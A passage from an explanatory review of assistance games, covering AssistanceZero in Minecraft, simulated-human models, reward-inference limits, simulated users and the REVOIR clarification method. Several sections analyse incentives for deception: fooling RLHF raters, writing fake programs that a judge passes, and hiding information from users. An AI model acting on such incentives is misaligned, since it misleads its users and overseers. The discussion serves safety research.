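Three other human models imitate recorded play through behavior cloning, which trains a network to predict what a person did in each situation. The network plays by sampling from its predictions. The recordings cover 18 episodes by five people. In half the episodes the person built alone, and in the rest an experienced player helped without seeing the plan. Two of the models each learned from a different half, and the third learned from all 18 episodes.

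This is very little data for a neural network. Laidlaw and colleagues augmented it by randomly swapping block types in both the building and the plan, so the network could also learn how people build wooden walls from a recording of someone building a stone one. The last three models use piKL, which adds tree search to each of the imitation models.

| Simulated human | Prediction error, person alone | Prediction error, person with assistant | House completed after 10 minutes | After 20 minutes |
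|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 12.23 | 12.24 | 99% | 100% |
| AlphaZero | 6.85 | 6.52 | 100% | 100% |
| Imitation, from solo play | 2.11 | 2.15 | 30% | 58% |
| Imitation, from assisted play | 2.13 | 2.06 | 40% | 71% |
| Imitation, from both | 1.89 | 1.99 | 41% | 71% |
| piKL, from solo play | 2.18 | 2.37 | 66% | 82% |
| piKL, from assisted play | 2.25 | 2.29 | 74% | 92% |
| piKL, from both | 1.98 | 2.20 | 75% | 91% |
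| Real people | – | – | 80% | 95% |

The prediction error is the cross-entropy, the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the action the person actually took. An error of 1.89 corresponds to a typical probability of about 15%, and an error of 6.85 to about 0.1%. The PPO model's typical probability is about one in 200,000. Guessing uniformly among 20,000 actions would give an error of 9.9, so the PPO model predicts people less well than uniform guessing. It probably puts nearly all its probability on a few efficient moves, while real people often do something else.

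The imitation models, by contrast, predict individual actions well but build much too slowly, which Laidlaw and colleagues attribute to compounding errors. The recordings contain only situations that people reached. A small mistake puts the model in a situation slightly unlike any of these, where it predicts less well and is more likely to make another mistake. If it had a 1% chance of leaving familiar situations at each step, it would have only a 37% chance of staying in them for 100 steps. The prediction error doesn't measure this drift, because it is calculated only on situations that real people reached.

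### How piKL combines imitation with search

In *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021) had found a similar weakness in chess. The best program for imitating players rated 1900 to 1999 appeared to play clearly worse than those players, except in very fast games. Strong players plan ahead, and a network that copies their moves doesn't necessarily learn to plan.

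Their remedy was to run Monte Carlo tree search with the imitation policy as its starting probabilities. The search uses the same kind of score as AssistanceZero, including a constant c that controls how strongly it favors moves with a high starting probability. The resulting policy π approximately maximizes

Σ π(a) Q(a) − λ D(τ ‖ π)

Here Q(a) is the value of action a, τ is the imitation policy, and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two policies. For a given number of simulations, λ grows with c, so the simulated human follows the imitation policy when c is very large and always picks the highest-value action when c is near zero.

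Suppose the imitation policy places a correct block, worth 1, with probability 30% and otherwise waits, which is worth 0. The combined policy places the block 32% of the time with λ = 10, 55% with λ = 1, and 93% with λ = 0.1.

In Minecraft, the search can calculate the reward for each block exactly because the simulated human sees the plan. Laidlaw and colleagues tried three values of c with the imitation model trained on all the recordings:

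| c | Prediction error, person alone | House completed after 5 minutes | After 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.28 | 60% | 82% |
| 30 | 1.98 | 44% | 75% |
| 50 | 1.91 | 36% | 65% |
| Real people | – | 42% | 80% |

They chose 30, which predicts people nearly as well as pure imitation and builds at close to their speed.

In board games, search had improved predictions of human moves as well as play. With search, Jacob and colleagues correctly predicted 54.3% of moves by the strongest chess players they tested, up from 53.2%, and 58.5% of moves by professional Go players, up from 57.8%. In Minecraft, search made all three imitation models slightly worse at prediction. One possible reason is that the Minecraft version had no estimate of value beyond the point where the search stopped, so it could plan only a short way ahead.

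### Training with one human and helping another

Laidlaw and colleagues trained an AssistanceZero assistant with each of the eight models, then tested each assistant with all eight for 100 episodes per pairing. In most pairings, the simulated human had to place or break fewer blocks with the assistant's help, and at least as much of the house was finished. Assistants trained with the piKL models did best overall, and those trained with the two reward maximizers did worst. This is a reason not to rely on the common assumption that people are rational apart from some noise.

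The comparison is somewhat lopsided because six of the eight test partners learned from the same 18 recordings. An assistant trained with any of these six was tested mostly with partners similar to the one it trained with, while an assistant trained with PPO or AlphaZero didn't have that advantage. The result is therefore good evidence that the piKL assistants can cope with different building speeds, but weaker evidence that they can cope with people unlike the five who were recorded. Laidlaw and colleagues used the assistant trained with the combined piKL model for their later tests, including those with real participants.

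The 2022 paper *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* had already taken a similar approach. It used search to imitate players of different skill levels and then trained a partner to work well with them.

### What a simulated human can't teach

In their formal definition, Laidlaw and colleagues let the human's policy depend only on the current state and θ, citing Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2016) for the claim that some optimal human policy has this form. But the 2016 result is that there is an optimal pair of policies in which the assistant's policy depends only on the state and *the assistant's belief*, and the human's depends only on those two and θ.

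The difference matters for teaching. Suppose a person in a half-prepared kitchen wants soup. If the assistant already knows this, the person should keep cooking, but if it believes the goal is salad, the person may do better to send a signal first. The state and θ are the same in both cases, so a human whose policy depends only on these must act the same way in both.

Such a human can still have fixed teaching habits, such as always marking out the foundation first. The teaching in the paperclip game also fits the assumption, because the human moves only once and the assistant's belief at that point is always the same. But the assumption rules out teaching that responds to what the assistant has understood. The human can't stop demonstrating once the assistant understands, try a different correction when the first one fails, or wait a few steps to see whether the assistant will continue a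 pattern by itself.

Laidlaw and colleagues departed from their definition by giving the imitation models a memory. This reduced the prediction error from 2.13 to 1.89 for people building alone, and from 2.12 to 1.99 for people with an assistant, so people's actions evidently depend on more than the current state. Memory helped more when people had no assistant to teach, so most of the benefit probably comes from something other than teaching. Laidlaw and colleagues suggest that memory lets one model represent people with different levels of skill, because it can infer the current player's skill from earlier moves.

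The models also had little chance to learn responsive teaching. Only nine recordings include an assistant, and that assistant was an experienced player who may have needed little teaching. The search in piKL further discourages teaching. It plans as though the assistant will do nothing, so it assigns no benefit to informing the assistant and penalizes any move that gives up reward to do so.

Training with a simulated human who doesn't try to teach the assistant may be the safer choice, since Milli and Dragan proved that overlooking a human's teaching is never worse than seeing teaching where there is none. But an assistant trained this way has little reason to learn that a person may be responding to the assistant's misunderstanding.

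### Telling mistakes from preferences

Every method for inferring goals needs some model of human error. If someone puts a wooden block in a stone wall, they may want wood there or they may have picked the wrong block. To recognize a mistake, the assistant needs to know what the person wanted, but it is watching the person to find that out.

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves that observation alone can't separate a person's reward function from their biases. The paper describes a person by a reward function R and a planner p, which turns R into behavior and includes all the person's biases. An observer sees only the resulting policy π = p(R), and for any reward function, some planner produces exactly that policy.

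Suppose someone builds a stone house. The natural explanation is that they want the house and are fairly good at building. But at least three others fit equally well:

- They want nothing, and build out of pure habit.
- They want to perform each separate action for its own sake.
- They want the opposite of what the natural explanation says, and are just as bad at getting what they want as the natural explanation says they are good at it.

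All of these explanations predict the same behavior, so even a perfect record of what the person does can't distinguish them. Scientists usually choose the simplest of such explanations, but Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this fails here. They measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest program that describes it. The natural explanation has to describe the person's goals and many biases, while the habit explanation needs little more than the behavior itself. The reversed explanation only adds two minus signs to the natural one, so it is hardly more complex. Their argument about simplicity is partly informal, because program length depends on the programming language.

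Economists who infer preferences from choices face a milder version of this problem, because they usually assume that people plan well. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that setting the reward for each action to the logarithm of its probability fits any observed behavior perfectly. Experiments that change people's circumstances can help rule out such reward functions. Some predictions about new circumstances are the same for every reward function that fits, so an assistant may not always need to find the right one.

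### Ways out of the circle

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that designers have to add assumptions about people that don't come from the observations. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues tested two such assumptions in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019). The first is that people are close to optimal. The second is that designers know what people want in some tasks, which lets them learn people's biases there, and that people plan the same way in other tasks.

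They simulated 12 kinds of people moving around a grid, including some who were short-sighted, overconfident or noisy. A neural network estimated each one's reward function, and the score was the share of the possible reward that a perfect planner would earn by acting on that estimate. Assuming that everyone was optimal gave an average of 67%, and assuming noisy rationality gave 80%. Learning the biases from tasks with known rewards gave 90%. When the network had neither known rewards nor a near-optimal planner to start from, it scored about 3%, which is roughly what one would expect from the impossibility result.

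The network was only an approximate planner, which lowered its score. With an optimal person, the version that learned biases scored 87%, while an exact planning calculation scored 98%. But the exact calculation scored only 9% when the person was noisily rational, because its assumptions about the person were wrong.

The Minecraft recordings fit the second assumption. Laidlaw and colleagues gave each person a blueprint, so the researchers knew θ and could treat any departure from the blueprint as a mistake. This avoids the circle for assigned tasks. It would be harder to do for people pursuing their own goals, who may change their minds halfway through and may make different errors from someone copying a blueprint.

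*Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) proposes using tasks with known rewards to learn a mapping from behavior to reward, without a separate model of how people plan. AssistanceZero's goal head learns a similar mapping, but from simulated behavior.

Human errors can even be informative if the assistant understands them. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), a rational person avoids a hole whatever their preferences are, so watching them reveals nothing. An overly optimistic person takes the risk and heads for the larger reward, which shows the observer where that reward is.

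### How accurate does the model have to be?

No model of people will be perfect, and Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) proved in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* that a small error in the model can cause a large error in the inferred reward. When actions are continuous, one can construct a person who behaves almost exactly as the model predicts but whose reward the model gets badly wrong. The construction is contrived, since it changes the person's behavior at exactly the actions the observer happened to see.

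They also proved a more hopeful result for people whose behavior varies smoothly with their preferences. If the true policy is π\* and the model is π̃, then on average

‖θ̃ − θ\*‖² ≤ (2/k) E[D(π\* ‖ π̃)]

The left side is the squared error in the inferred θ, and the expectation on the right is over the situations the real person reaches. The constant k is larger when actions indicate θ more precisely. The main condition, strong log-concavity, roughly means that raising the reward for chocolate never makes someone who already prefers chocolate switch to vanilla. Many natural biases satisfy it, but Hong and colleagues found a simple navigation task that doesn't.

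They checked the result with recordings of ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. As the model changed gradually from a near-optimal pilot into an imitation of these players, the estimate of where the players were trying to land improved steadily. This is encouraging, but θ was a single number, the position of the landing pad. The proof assumes that the correct model would identify θ uniquely, so it doesn't resolve the problem Armstrong and Mindermann raised.

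The divergence in this bound is the prediction error minus a constant for the randomness in people's behavior. The bound is therefore a reason to choose the simulated human with the lowest prediction error, which in Minecraft was pure imitation. Yet the piKL models seemed to train better assistants. The bound covers only situations real people reach, while an assistant in training sees the situations the simulated human reaches. An imitation model can therefore predict people well and still drift into situations people rarely reach, which gives the assistant unrealistic games to learn from.

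### Simulated users in conversation

Developers of conversational assistants now have to choose a human model too, because they often train and test with a language model that simulates the user. They usually prompt a general-purpose model to act like a person with a certain goal. *SimulatorArena* (2025) found that these simulated users are often wordier and more polite than real ones.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, measured the difference between simulated and real users in customer service. They had 451 people and 31 simulated users work through the same 165 tasks, such as changing a flight or returning a purchase, with the same AI agent. They combined measures of behavior, task success and ratings into an index from 0 to 100. Groups of real people scored 92.7 when compared with each other, and the best simulated user scored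 76.0.

The simulated users gave too much information at the start and rarely complained. For example, 29% of real people's messages were short, compared with 1% of GPT-4o's. The agent completed 63.6% of tasks with real people but up to 77.8% with simulated users, so a developer who tested only in simulation would overestimate the agent's performance. More capable models were not reliably more realistic. In a small trial, telling a simulated user how real people behave made some of its behavior more human but lowered its overall index from 70.9 to 64.6.

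These differences carry over into training. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, trained copies of one small language model with different simulated users. One was a role-player, a language model prompted to play the user, and another had learned to imitate the human side of real chat logs. In a study with 283 people, participants preferred the assistant trained with the role-player to the untrained one 51% of the time, which is no better than chance. They preferred the assistant trained with the imitator 58% of the time.

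Suh and colleagues also tested each assistant with simulated users it hadn't trained with, much as Laidlaw and colleagues did in Minecraft. The assistant trained with the basic role-player scored 88.5 out of 100 with that user, but 73.0 with an imitator built from separate chat logs. The assistant trained with the first imitator scored 88.7 and 82.8. Using a larger language model as the simulated user produced better assistants only when that model had learned from real conversations.

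The four specially trained simulators in the customer-service study scored poorly, at 46.9 to 67.2, which seems to conflict with the chat study's findings on imitation. Zhou and colleagues think these models had trouble following the detailed instructions for each task. The chat study used open-ended conversations, where following instructions matters less. It also judged simulators by the assistants they produced, not by how closely they resembled people. A simulator that is good for training in one setting may therefore imitate people poorly in another.

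An imitator can also become outdated, however accurately it copies people, because people adapt to the assistant they are using. The first imitator learned from people's chats with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the Minecraft recordings with an assistant show people working with a skilled human. As training changes the assistant, real users would change their behavior too, but a fixed simulator would keep responding as people did to the assistant in its data. Suh and colleagues suggest retraining the simulator as the assistant trains, which would require new recordings of real people.

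## Tests of the Minecraft assistant against imitation and with people

AssistanceZero easily outperformed PPO, but PPO had hardly built anything. Developers usually start training an AI assistant by having it imitate people, so Laidlaw and colleagues also built two imitation-based assistants for the Minecraft game. They compared all three in simulation, then had 16 people build houses with the stronger kind of imitation-based assistant, with AssistanceZero, and with a skilled human helper.

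### Two rivals that learn by imitation

The first alternative assistant works like code completion. Tools such as GitHub Copilot use a network trained on a huge collection of programs to suggest what the programmer will probably type next. A similar network for Minecraft needs many examples of people building, but Laidlaw and colleagues had only 18 recordings. They therefore had the simulated human that imitates those recordings play 10,000 building games. Then they removed the plans from the data and trained a network to predict the builder's next action.

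This pretrained predictor acts as an assistant by doing what it predicts the human will do. To keep it from acting on weak guesses, Laidlaw and colleagues raised its predicted probabilities to the power 1/0.3, or about 3.3, and rescaled them to add up to one. Suppose the network predicts a 30% chance that the human will wait and a 70% chance that the human will place a block. If the whole 70% is on one block, the assistant places that block 94% of the time. If the 70% is spread evenly over ten blocks, each has only 7%, and the assistant waits 93% of the time.

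The second assistant used for comparison is the same network after supervised fine-tuning, or further training on a small set of good examples. Developers of language models often use answers written by people as the examples. Laidlaw and colleagues fine-tuned the network on the nine recordings in which an experienced player helped someone build without seeing the plan. The assistant can't see the plan either, so that player's choices are sensible to imitate.

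A network can easily memorize nine games without learning anything general from them. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore tried 540 combinations of settings, such as the learning rate and the number of passes through the recordings. They tested each version in 100 games, retested the best 20 in 1,000 games each, and kept the one that built the largest share of the house. The selected version had started from the pretrained predictor without the layers that choose actions, so it could reuse what the predictor had learned about houses while learning from scratch how a helper behaves.

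### The comparison in simulation

Laidlaw and colleagues tested all three assistants with the simulated human they considered best, which combines imitation with search:

| Assistant | House completed | Human's placements and breaks | Share built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 245 | – |
| Pretrained predictor | 89.8% | 240 | 2.3% |
| Fine-tuned to imitate an expert | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
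| AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

AssistanceZero saved the human 66 actions (±11), or 27%. The rival assistants each saved four or five, which is hardly more than their margin of error of ±4.

The test favored AssistanceZero in one respect, because it had trained with the same simulated human used in the test. Laidlaw and colleagues had chosen the fine-tuned assistant's settings using a different simulated human, which imitates people without any search. But AssistanceZero also helped this second simulated human, which took 159 actions instead of 200, so familiarity with the test partner can't explain most of the gap.

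The predictor is weak partly because of its design. Correctly guessing the block the human is about to place saves the human one action, but while the human is laying one wall, a helper may be more useful on the opposite wall or the roof. Laidlaw and colleagues argue that an assistant's actions should complement the user's, and predicting the user's next action doesn't teach it to do this.

The fine-tuned rival learned from someone who was helping, so its failure needs another explanation, which is probably that it had too few examples. It learned from nine games, all played by an expert, and these would rarely show how to recover from a beginner's mistakes. AssistanceZero's policy also learns by imitation, since it copies the moves its search chose, but it had thousands of games to learn from, in situations that its own play had produced. Imitating a few expert games therefore works badly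 here, but an imitator with thousands of expert games might do much better.

### Sixteen people build the same house five times

For the human study, Laidlaw and colleagues gave each of the 16 participants a different house from the test set. Each person first built the house alone for practice, then built it four more times:

- alone;
- with the fine-tuned imitation assistant;
- with AssistanceZero;
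- with an experienced Minecraft player from the researchers' own institution, who was not an author of the paper.

Laidlaw and colleagues note that none of the helpers, including the human one, had seen the houses before.

People get faster when they build the same house repeatedly, so a helper that always came last would seem better than it was. The researchers therefore ordered the conditions using a Latin square, in which every condition appears equally often in each position. They also told participants nothing about the helpers, not even whether the three differed. Participants who knew that a helper was human, or was the researchers' new method, might have rated it more kindly.

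After each round, participants rated the helper's overall usefulness from 1 to 5. Laidlaw and colleagues give these averages, with 90% confidence intervals:

| Helper | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Imitation assistant | 1.7 ± 0.3 |
| AssistanceZero | 3.1 ± 0.4 |
| Human expert | 4.0 ± 0.5 |

AssistanceZero clearly beat the imitation assistant, which participants described as not helpful at all. AssistanceZero's rating was about 60% of the way from the imitation assistant's to the human expert's. Laidlaw and colleagues call AssistanceZero "nearly as helpful" as the expert in a figure caption, but they say in their discussion that a sizeable gap remains. The ratings fit the discussion better than the caption, since AssistanceZero's 3.1 is only just above the middle of the scale.

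The researchers also counted the blocks that each participant placed or broke, and divided this by the number the same person had needed alone. This adjusts for differences in house size and in how efficiently people build. With AssistanceZero, participants needed significantly fewer actions than they did alone (p < 0.05). The researchers used a one-sided test, which checks only for a decrease and so makes the 5% threshold easier to reach. The result is good evidence that the assistant reduced participants' building work, but with 16 people, the size of the reduction is uncertain. The measure also leaves out walking and any time people spent checking what the assistant was doing.

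### Foundations, roofs and corrections

The most useful thing the assistant could do depended on how much of the plan it could infer. It could dig out a foundation once the participant had marked the edge, but a roof required more information. In one recording, the participant started the roof and then left to work on another part of the house. The assistant continued the roof, apparently having inferred enough of the pattern from the first few blocks.

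Participants were particularly impressed by how the assistant responded to corrections. In another recording, it builds the stone walls one block too high. The participant breaks one of the extra blocks, and the assistant then helps break the rest. Nobody programmed a rule for this, and the participant could not explain the mistake to the assistant in words.

Bayes' rule shows why one broken block can be enough. Suppose the assistant thinks there is a 70% chance that the walls should be four blocks high and a 30% chance that they should be three. Each block in the fourth row is then worth 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 on average, so the assistant builds the row. The human now breaks one of these blocks. If the walls should be three high, suppose the chance of this action was 20%. If they should be four high, the human would do it only by mistake, with a chance of 1%. The new probability of three-block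 walls is

(0.3 × 0.20) / (0.3 × 0.20 + 0.7 × 0.01) ≈ 0.90

Removing each of the remaining blocks is now worth about 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, so the assistant starts breaking the row it just built. Undoing a mistake carries no penalty, because removing a wrong block gives the same shared reward as placing a right one.

AssistanceZero's network only approximates this calculation. But most of the training houses have walls with level tops, so a broken block at one end of a row can also inform the network's prediction about the other end.

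The assistant keeps what it learns from a correction only for the current game, because the network's weights stay fixed while a person plays and only its memory of the game changes. Someone who always wants low walls would have to correct the wall height again in the next game.

The same reasoning can also lead the assistant to make mistakes. If people broke correct blocks 5% of the time instead of 1%, the probability of three-block walls in the example would rise to only 63%. That is still above one half, so the assistant would start to demolish the row, and a person who had broken a block by accident would have to put a block back to stop it. The game gives people time to do so. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac call the literal assistant in their Tetris example incorrigible only in the short term, since the human there has a single move left. A Minecraft house takes hundreds of moves, so a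 person whose first correction fails can break another block.

### How much the study supports

The 16 participants were all under 40, and they all copied houses from the same collection as the training houses. The study didn't test the assistant with people designing their own houses, who might change their minds halfway through or want something unlike anything in the collection. It also didn't test any task besides building.

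The assistant can hinder a partner who builds in an unfamiliar way. In simulation, Laidlaw and colleagues paired it with a builder trained by PPO to maximize reward, which behaves very unlike a person. With the assistant's help, this builder took 450 actions instead of 389, perhaps because it had to undo some of the assistant's work. This doesn't cast doubt on the results with people, who resemble the assistant's training partner much more closely.

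The most important missing comparison is with RLHF, the method that assistance games are meant to improve on. Laidlaw and colleagues give several reasons for leaving it out. Standard RLHF treats the assistant as the only player, while the Minecraft game has two. Its raters also compare single responses to the same conversation, which in Minecraft would mean comparing single moves. More than half of an assistant's actions are usually movement, and a rater would struggle to say whether moving left is more helpful than moving up. Finally, supervised fine-tuning alone often performs nearly as well as RLHF in language models.

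Raters would have difficulty comparing single moves, but they could compare longer clips of play instead. The last reason is weaker, because fine-tuning works well in language models that have already learned a great deal from pretraining, but in Minecraft it produced an assistant that barely helped. We don't know how much RLHF could have improved that assistant. The study therefore shows that AssistanceZero beats the first stage of the usual training process in this game, but doesn't show whether it beats the whole process.

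### Safety claims that the study leaves untested

Laidlaw and colleagues present assistance games as a way to remove an incentive for deception. In RLHF, an assistant can get a high score by fooling the rater, but in an assistance game the score depends on the true goal, so an assistant gains nothing by only looking helpful. This follows from the definition of the game, as long as training scores the true goal correctly, which is easy in Minecraft.

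The experiment gave the assistant almost no opportunity to deceive, because the players couldn't exchange messages and participants could check every block against the blueprint. A test of the claim would need a task where some mistakes are hard for people to see, and an RLHF assistant for comparison. Laidlaw and colleagues suggest programming tasks in which the human can't see some of the tests that determine the reward, but they didn't run this experiment.

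The paper also cites Russell's argument that assistance games could be the core of a solution to controlling superintelligent AI. The Minecraft game doesn't test this directly, because the human has no off switch and the assistant has no action that would prevent people from stopping it. Accepting a correction to a wall is also easier than accepting shutdown, because the assistant can go on earning reward after the correction. Russell's argument does require that an assistant can remain uncertain about a complicated goal and revise its view when a person objects, and the experiment supports this more modest claim.

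### What others have done with the code

Laidlaw and colleagues released their code and trained models, with instructions for playing alongside the assistants. The Python package index PyPI (2025) lists an October 27, 2025 release of the code. No other group appears to have published a replication of the human study or a better result on MBAG. *AssistanceZero* has had some influence on research on other problems, and *AI Coaching for Accelerating Human Skill Development with Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites it.

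The most visible use of the code was BlockAssist, a demonstration by Gensyn, a company building a network for training AI on many people's computers. As in MBAG, the player and the assistant worked on a structure whose design only the player knew. According to Gensyn's *BlockAssist*, the structures came from a changing list that included cottages, towers, greenhouses and docks, and players tried to finish as quickly as possible. The program then trained a new model on the recorded session, using the player's own machine, and uploaded the model to a public website.

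BlockAssist therefore added further training on the person it was helping, which the original assistant lacked. In principle, this could spare players from repeating the same correction in every house. Gensyn told players that every block they placed would make the assistant smarter, but its announcement included no measurements. One person's sessions also provide very little data compared with the millions of steps in the original training. A player who finished faster each time might simply have been getting better at the game.

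According to Gensyn's *BlockAssist (Paused)*, the now-retired project was meant to show how learning could take place across many small computers, so it was not designed to test assistance games. In *Introducing CodeAssist*, Gensyn applied the idea to an assistant for programming exercises and promised regular technical reports on how well it works.

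## Assistants that converse: asking or acting when a request is ambiguous

The Minecraft players couldn't talk, but most people use AI assistants by talking to them. Developers often train these assistants with RLHF, in which people compare answers and the assistant learns to produce the kind they prefer. Laidlaw and colleagues argue that assistance games could do better than RLHF.

One reason is that RLHF creates an incentive to fool raters. Another is that RLHF usually compares single answers. A question such as "Which version do you mean?" accomplishes nothing in its own turn, so it can easily lose to a plausible guess. An assistant that maximizes reward over a whole conversation has a reason to ask, because the user's reply improves its later responses.

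Developers could also have raters judge whole conversations, which would give the assistant more reason to ask questions, even without an assistance game. But the assistant could still gain by fooling the raters.

### What is lost by learning first and acting later

*Post-mortem-ing my earliest ML research paper, 7 years later* describes an older plan for alignment that separated learning from acting. The plan was to infer a reward function for human values from a huge record of behavior, such as the internet, and then train an AI to maximize it. RLHF often has the same two stages, but with a model of raters' preferences in place of human values. Woodward and colleagues point out that this order has a weakness, because people often give their feedback before training begins, when they know least about what would help the assistant.

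*Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (2020), by Rohin Shah and coauthors, treats reward learning as an assistance game with an extra rule that the assistant can only ask questions in the first phase and only act in the second. Removing the rule can't lower the best achievable reward, since the assistant could still choose to follow it.

In their main example, a robot has to bake a pie for someone who is busy elsewhere and hasn't said which filling they want. Every pie needs the same dough, so the robot makes the dough first and asks about the filling when the person returns. Suppose the dough takes 20 minutes, baking takes 40, and the person returns after 20. The pie is ready after 60 minutes. A robot that had to finish learning before it acted wouldn't start the dough until the person returned, and the pie would be ready after 80 minutes.

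Acting can also reveal which questions matter. In another version, the robot knows that the person wants apple pie, but some of the apples may have worms, and it doesn't know whether to put those in the compost or the trash. If it can ask at any time, it asks only when it finds a worm. But if it has to ask all its questions in advance, it must either bother the person about worms it may never find or risk putting the wormy apples in the wrong bin.

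A chatbot trained with RLHF can ask its users questions, so it is less restricted than the two-phase robot. But its training fixes in advance what counts as a good answer, and doesn't directly reward it for finding out what a particular user wants.

### A chat as an assistance game

Laidlaw and colleagues sketch how developers could train a language model in an assistance game instead. The players' messages are their actions, and the conversation so far is the state. θ is a plain-language description of a task, drawn from a large collection of things people might want done. One language model sees the description and plays the user, while the assistant sees only the user's messages. When the user ends the conversation, another language model reads the description and judges whether the assistant completed the task. Many tasks would be too complicated to explain in a message or two, so the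 assistant would have a reason to ask questions.

Laidlaw and colleagues expect this to reduce the incentive for deception. An assistant that tricked the simulated user into accepting bad work would still get a low reward, because the judge knows the task and is as capable as the assistant.

The argument depends on how well the judge can tell working programs from ones that only look finished. Suppose an assistant can try to write a working program, succeeding 60% of the time and admitting failure otherwise, or it can write a fake that only looks finished. If the judge passes every working program and 70% of the fakes, training will favor the fakes. The judge has an advantage over an ordinary rater because it can read the full task description, but the assistant now has an incentive to deceive the judge instead of the rater.

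Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) ran into a harmless version of this problem in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*. They had a language model judge answers to ambiguous questions, such as who played Santa in *Miracle on 34th Street*, a 1947 film with several remakes. One model, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, tended to cover every possibility, and here it listed actors from four versions. The judge did not mark answers down for including extra possibilities. When this model reasoned before answering, its direct answers outscored those of assistants that could ask what the user meant. Nobody was deceived, but an assistant trained on these scores would learn to list everything.

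An incomplete task description causes a different problem. Suppose a user wants an email asking the landlord to fix the heating, and would hate for it to mention their late rent, but the description covers only the heating. The judge then gives full marks to an email that apologizes for the rent. The assistant also has no reason to ask what it should avoid, since the reply can't affect its reward. The simulated user in the film experiment had instructions to answer "That is irrelevant" to any question that went beyond its background information. Training with such a user could teach an assistant not to ask about preferences its designers forgot to include.

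Even with a perfect judge, an assistant can have reasons to keep things from the user. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (2025) proves that an assistant that shares the human's reward must sometimes interfere with what the human sees to do as well as possible. For example, if people choose only by immediate outcomes, the assistant may hide some information from them to find out what they prefer. That particular incentive disappears if people can tell the assistant their preferences, which is an argument for letting the human and the assistant talk.

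### When a question is worth asking

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues turned the general definition into what they call a conversational assistance game. Its state combines the outside world, such as a kitchen or a collection of code, with the messages so far. The user begins with a request, and the players then take turns sending messages or acting in the world. The hidden θ is the user's intent in plain words, such as "the 1994 film". Both players receive the reward

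R = G(s, θ) − C(aᴴ, aᴿ)

Here G measures how well the final state s serves the user's intent, and counts only when the conversation ends. C measures the burden on the user of reading questions, writing replies or receiving the wrong action. Users can set the size of each burden, and the assistant knows these settings.

Once the designers fix a model of the user, the assistant faces a POMDP, as in other assistance games. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues approximate the solution with REVOIR (Rational Enquiry via Value-of-Information Reasoning), which prompts an existing language model to carry out each step of the calculation.

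In the experiment with ambiguous questions, the model first listed five things the user might mean and scored each from 0 to 10 for how well it fitted the conversation. Dividing each score by the total gives a weight, so scores of 8, 6, 4, 1 and 1 become 40%, 30%, 20%, 5% and 5%. These weights are used in place of the probabilities that Bayes' rule would give. Calculating those properly would require the probability of each message under each intent, and language models' estimates of this can change with typos or the length of the text. The weights are not guaranteed to be accurate, but the model can revise its list after every message and add an intent it missed at the start, whereas strict Bayesian updating would leave that intent at zero.

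REVOIR then estimates the value of acting now by drafting an answer, scoring it against each possible intent, averaging the scores using the weights, and subtracting the cost. To estimate the value of asking, it drafts five questions. For each question, it simulates the user's reply under each possible intent, updates the weights, and estimates what acting would then be worth. It averages these estimates across the intents and subtracts the cost of the exchange. If the result for the best question is higher than the value of acting now, REVOIR asks that question.

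Suppose the assistant thinks there is a 70% chance that the user means the 1947 film, where Edmund Gwenn played Santa, and a 30% chance that they mean the 1994 remake, with Richard Attenborough. The right name is worth 1 and the wrong one 0. Answering "Edmund Gwenn" is worth 0.7 on average. Asking which film the user means leads to the right answer every time. If having to read the question and reply reduces the value by 0.1, asking is worth 0.9, so the assistant should ask. It should answer at once only if the reduction is more than 0.3.

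Now suppose the user can correct a wrong answer, also at a cost of 0.1. The assistant answers "Edmund Gwenn", and 70% of the time the user is satisfied. Otherwise the user writes that they meant the remake, and the assistant names Attenborough. Acting first is now worth

0.7 + 0.3 × (1 − 0.1) = 0.97

This is better than the 0.9 from asking, because every user has to answer a question but only some have to correct a mistake.

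Asking first can be better when mistakes do damage. Suppose the assistant has to delete one of two folders, with the same odds, and deleting the wrong one causes a loss of 0.5 even if the user can later restore most of it. Acting first is worth 0.7 + 0.3 × (0.9 − 0.5) = 0.82, so the assistant should ask. In Minecraft, undoing a misplaced block took one action, so building first and accepting corrections was reasonable.

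Many earlier methods ask the question with the highest expected information gain, meaning the one expected to reduce uncertainty most. This can waste the user's time. For example, the 1947 film also exists in a colorized version. Once the user has said they mean the 1947 film, an assistant might be completely unsure which version they watched. Asking would provide as much information as any yes-or-no question can, but Edmund Gwenn plays Santa in both versions, so the value of information is zero and REVOIR wouldn't ask.

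### Testing REVOIR on ambiguous questions

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues first tested REVOIR on CondAmbigQA, a collection of ambiguous questions. One language model played a user who had one of a question's possible meanings in mind, and another scored the final answer between 0 and 1. REVOIR used a separate model of the user, so it couldn't predict the replies perfectly.

The cost of a message depended on its length. With a budget of 50 words for the user's messages, for example, a reply of up to 50 words had no cost, and one of 60 words had a cost of 0.2. REVOIR's rivals included a version that maximized information gain, one that asked until its belief was concentrated enough, and an ordinary assistant prompted to reason and then decide for itself whether to ask. These are the results for a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, with a 50-word budget for the user and 100 words for the assistant where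 the method used budgets:

| Method | Questions, if the first answer is final | Score | Questions plus corrections, if the user can correct | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer immediately | 0 | 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 |
| Prompted assistant | 3.8 | 0.54 | 5.1 | 0.57 |
| Ask until confident | 3.9 | 0.52 | 11.9 | 0.54 |
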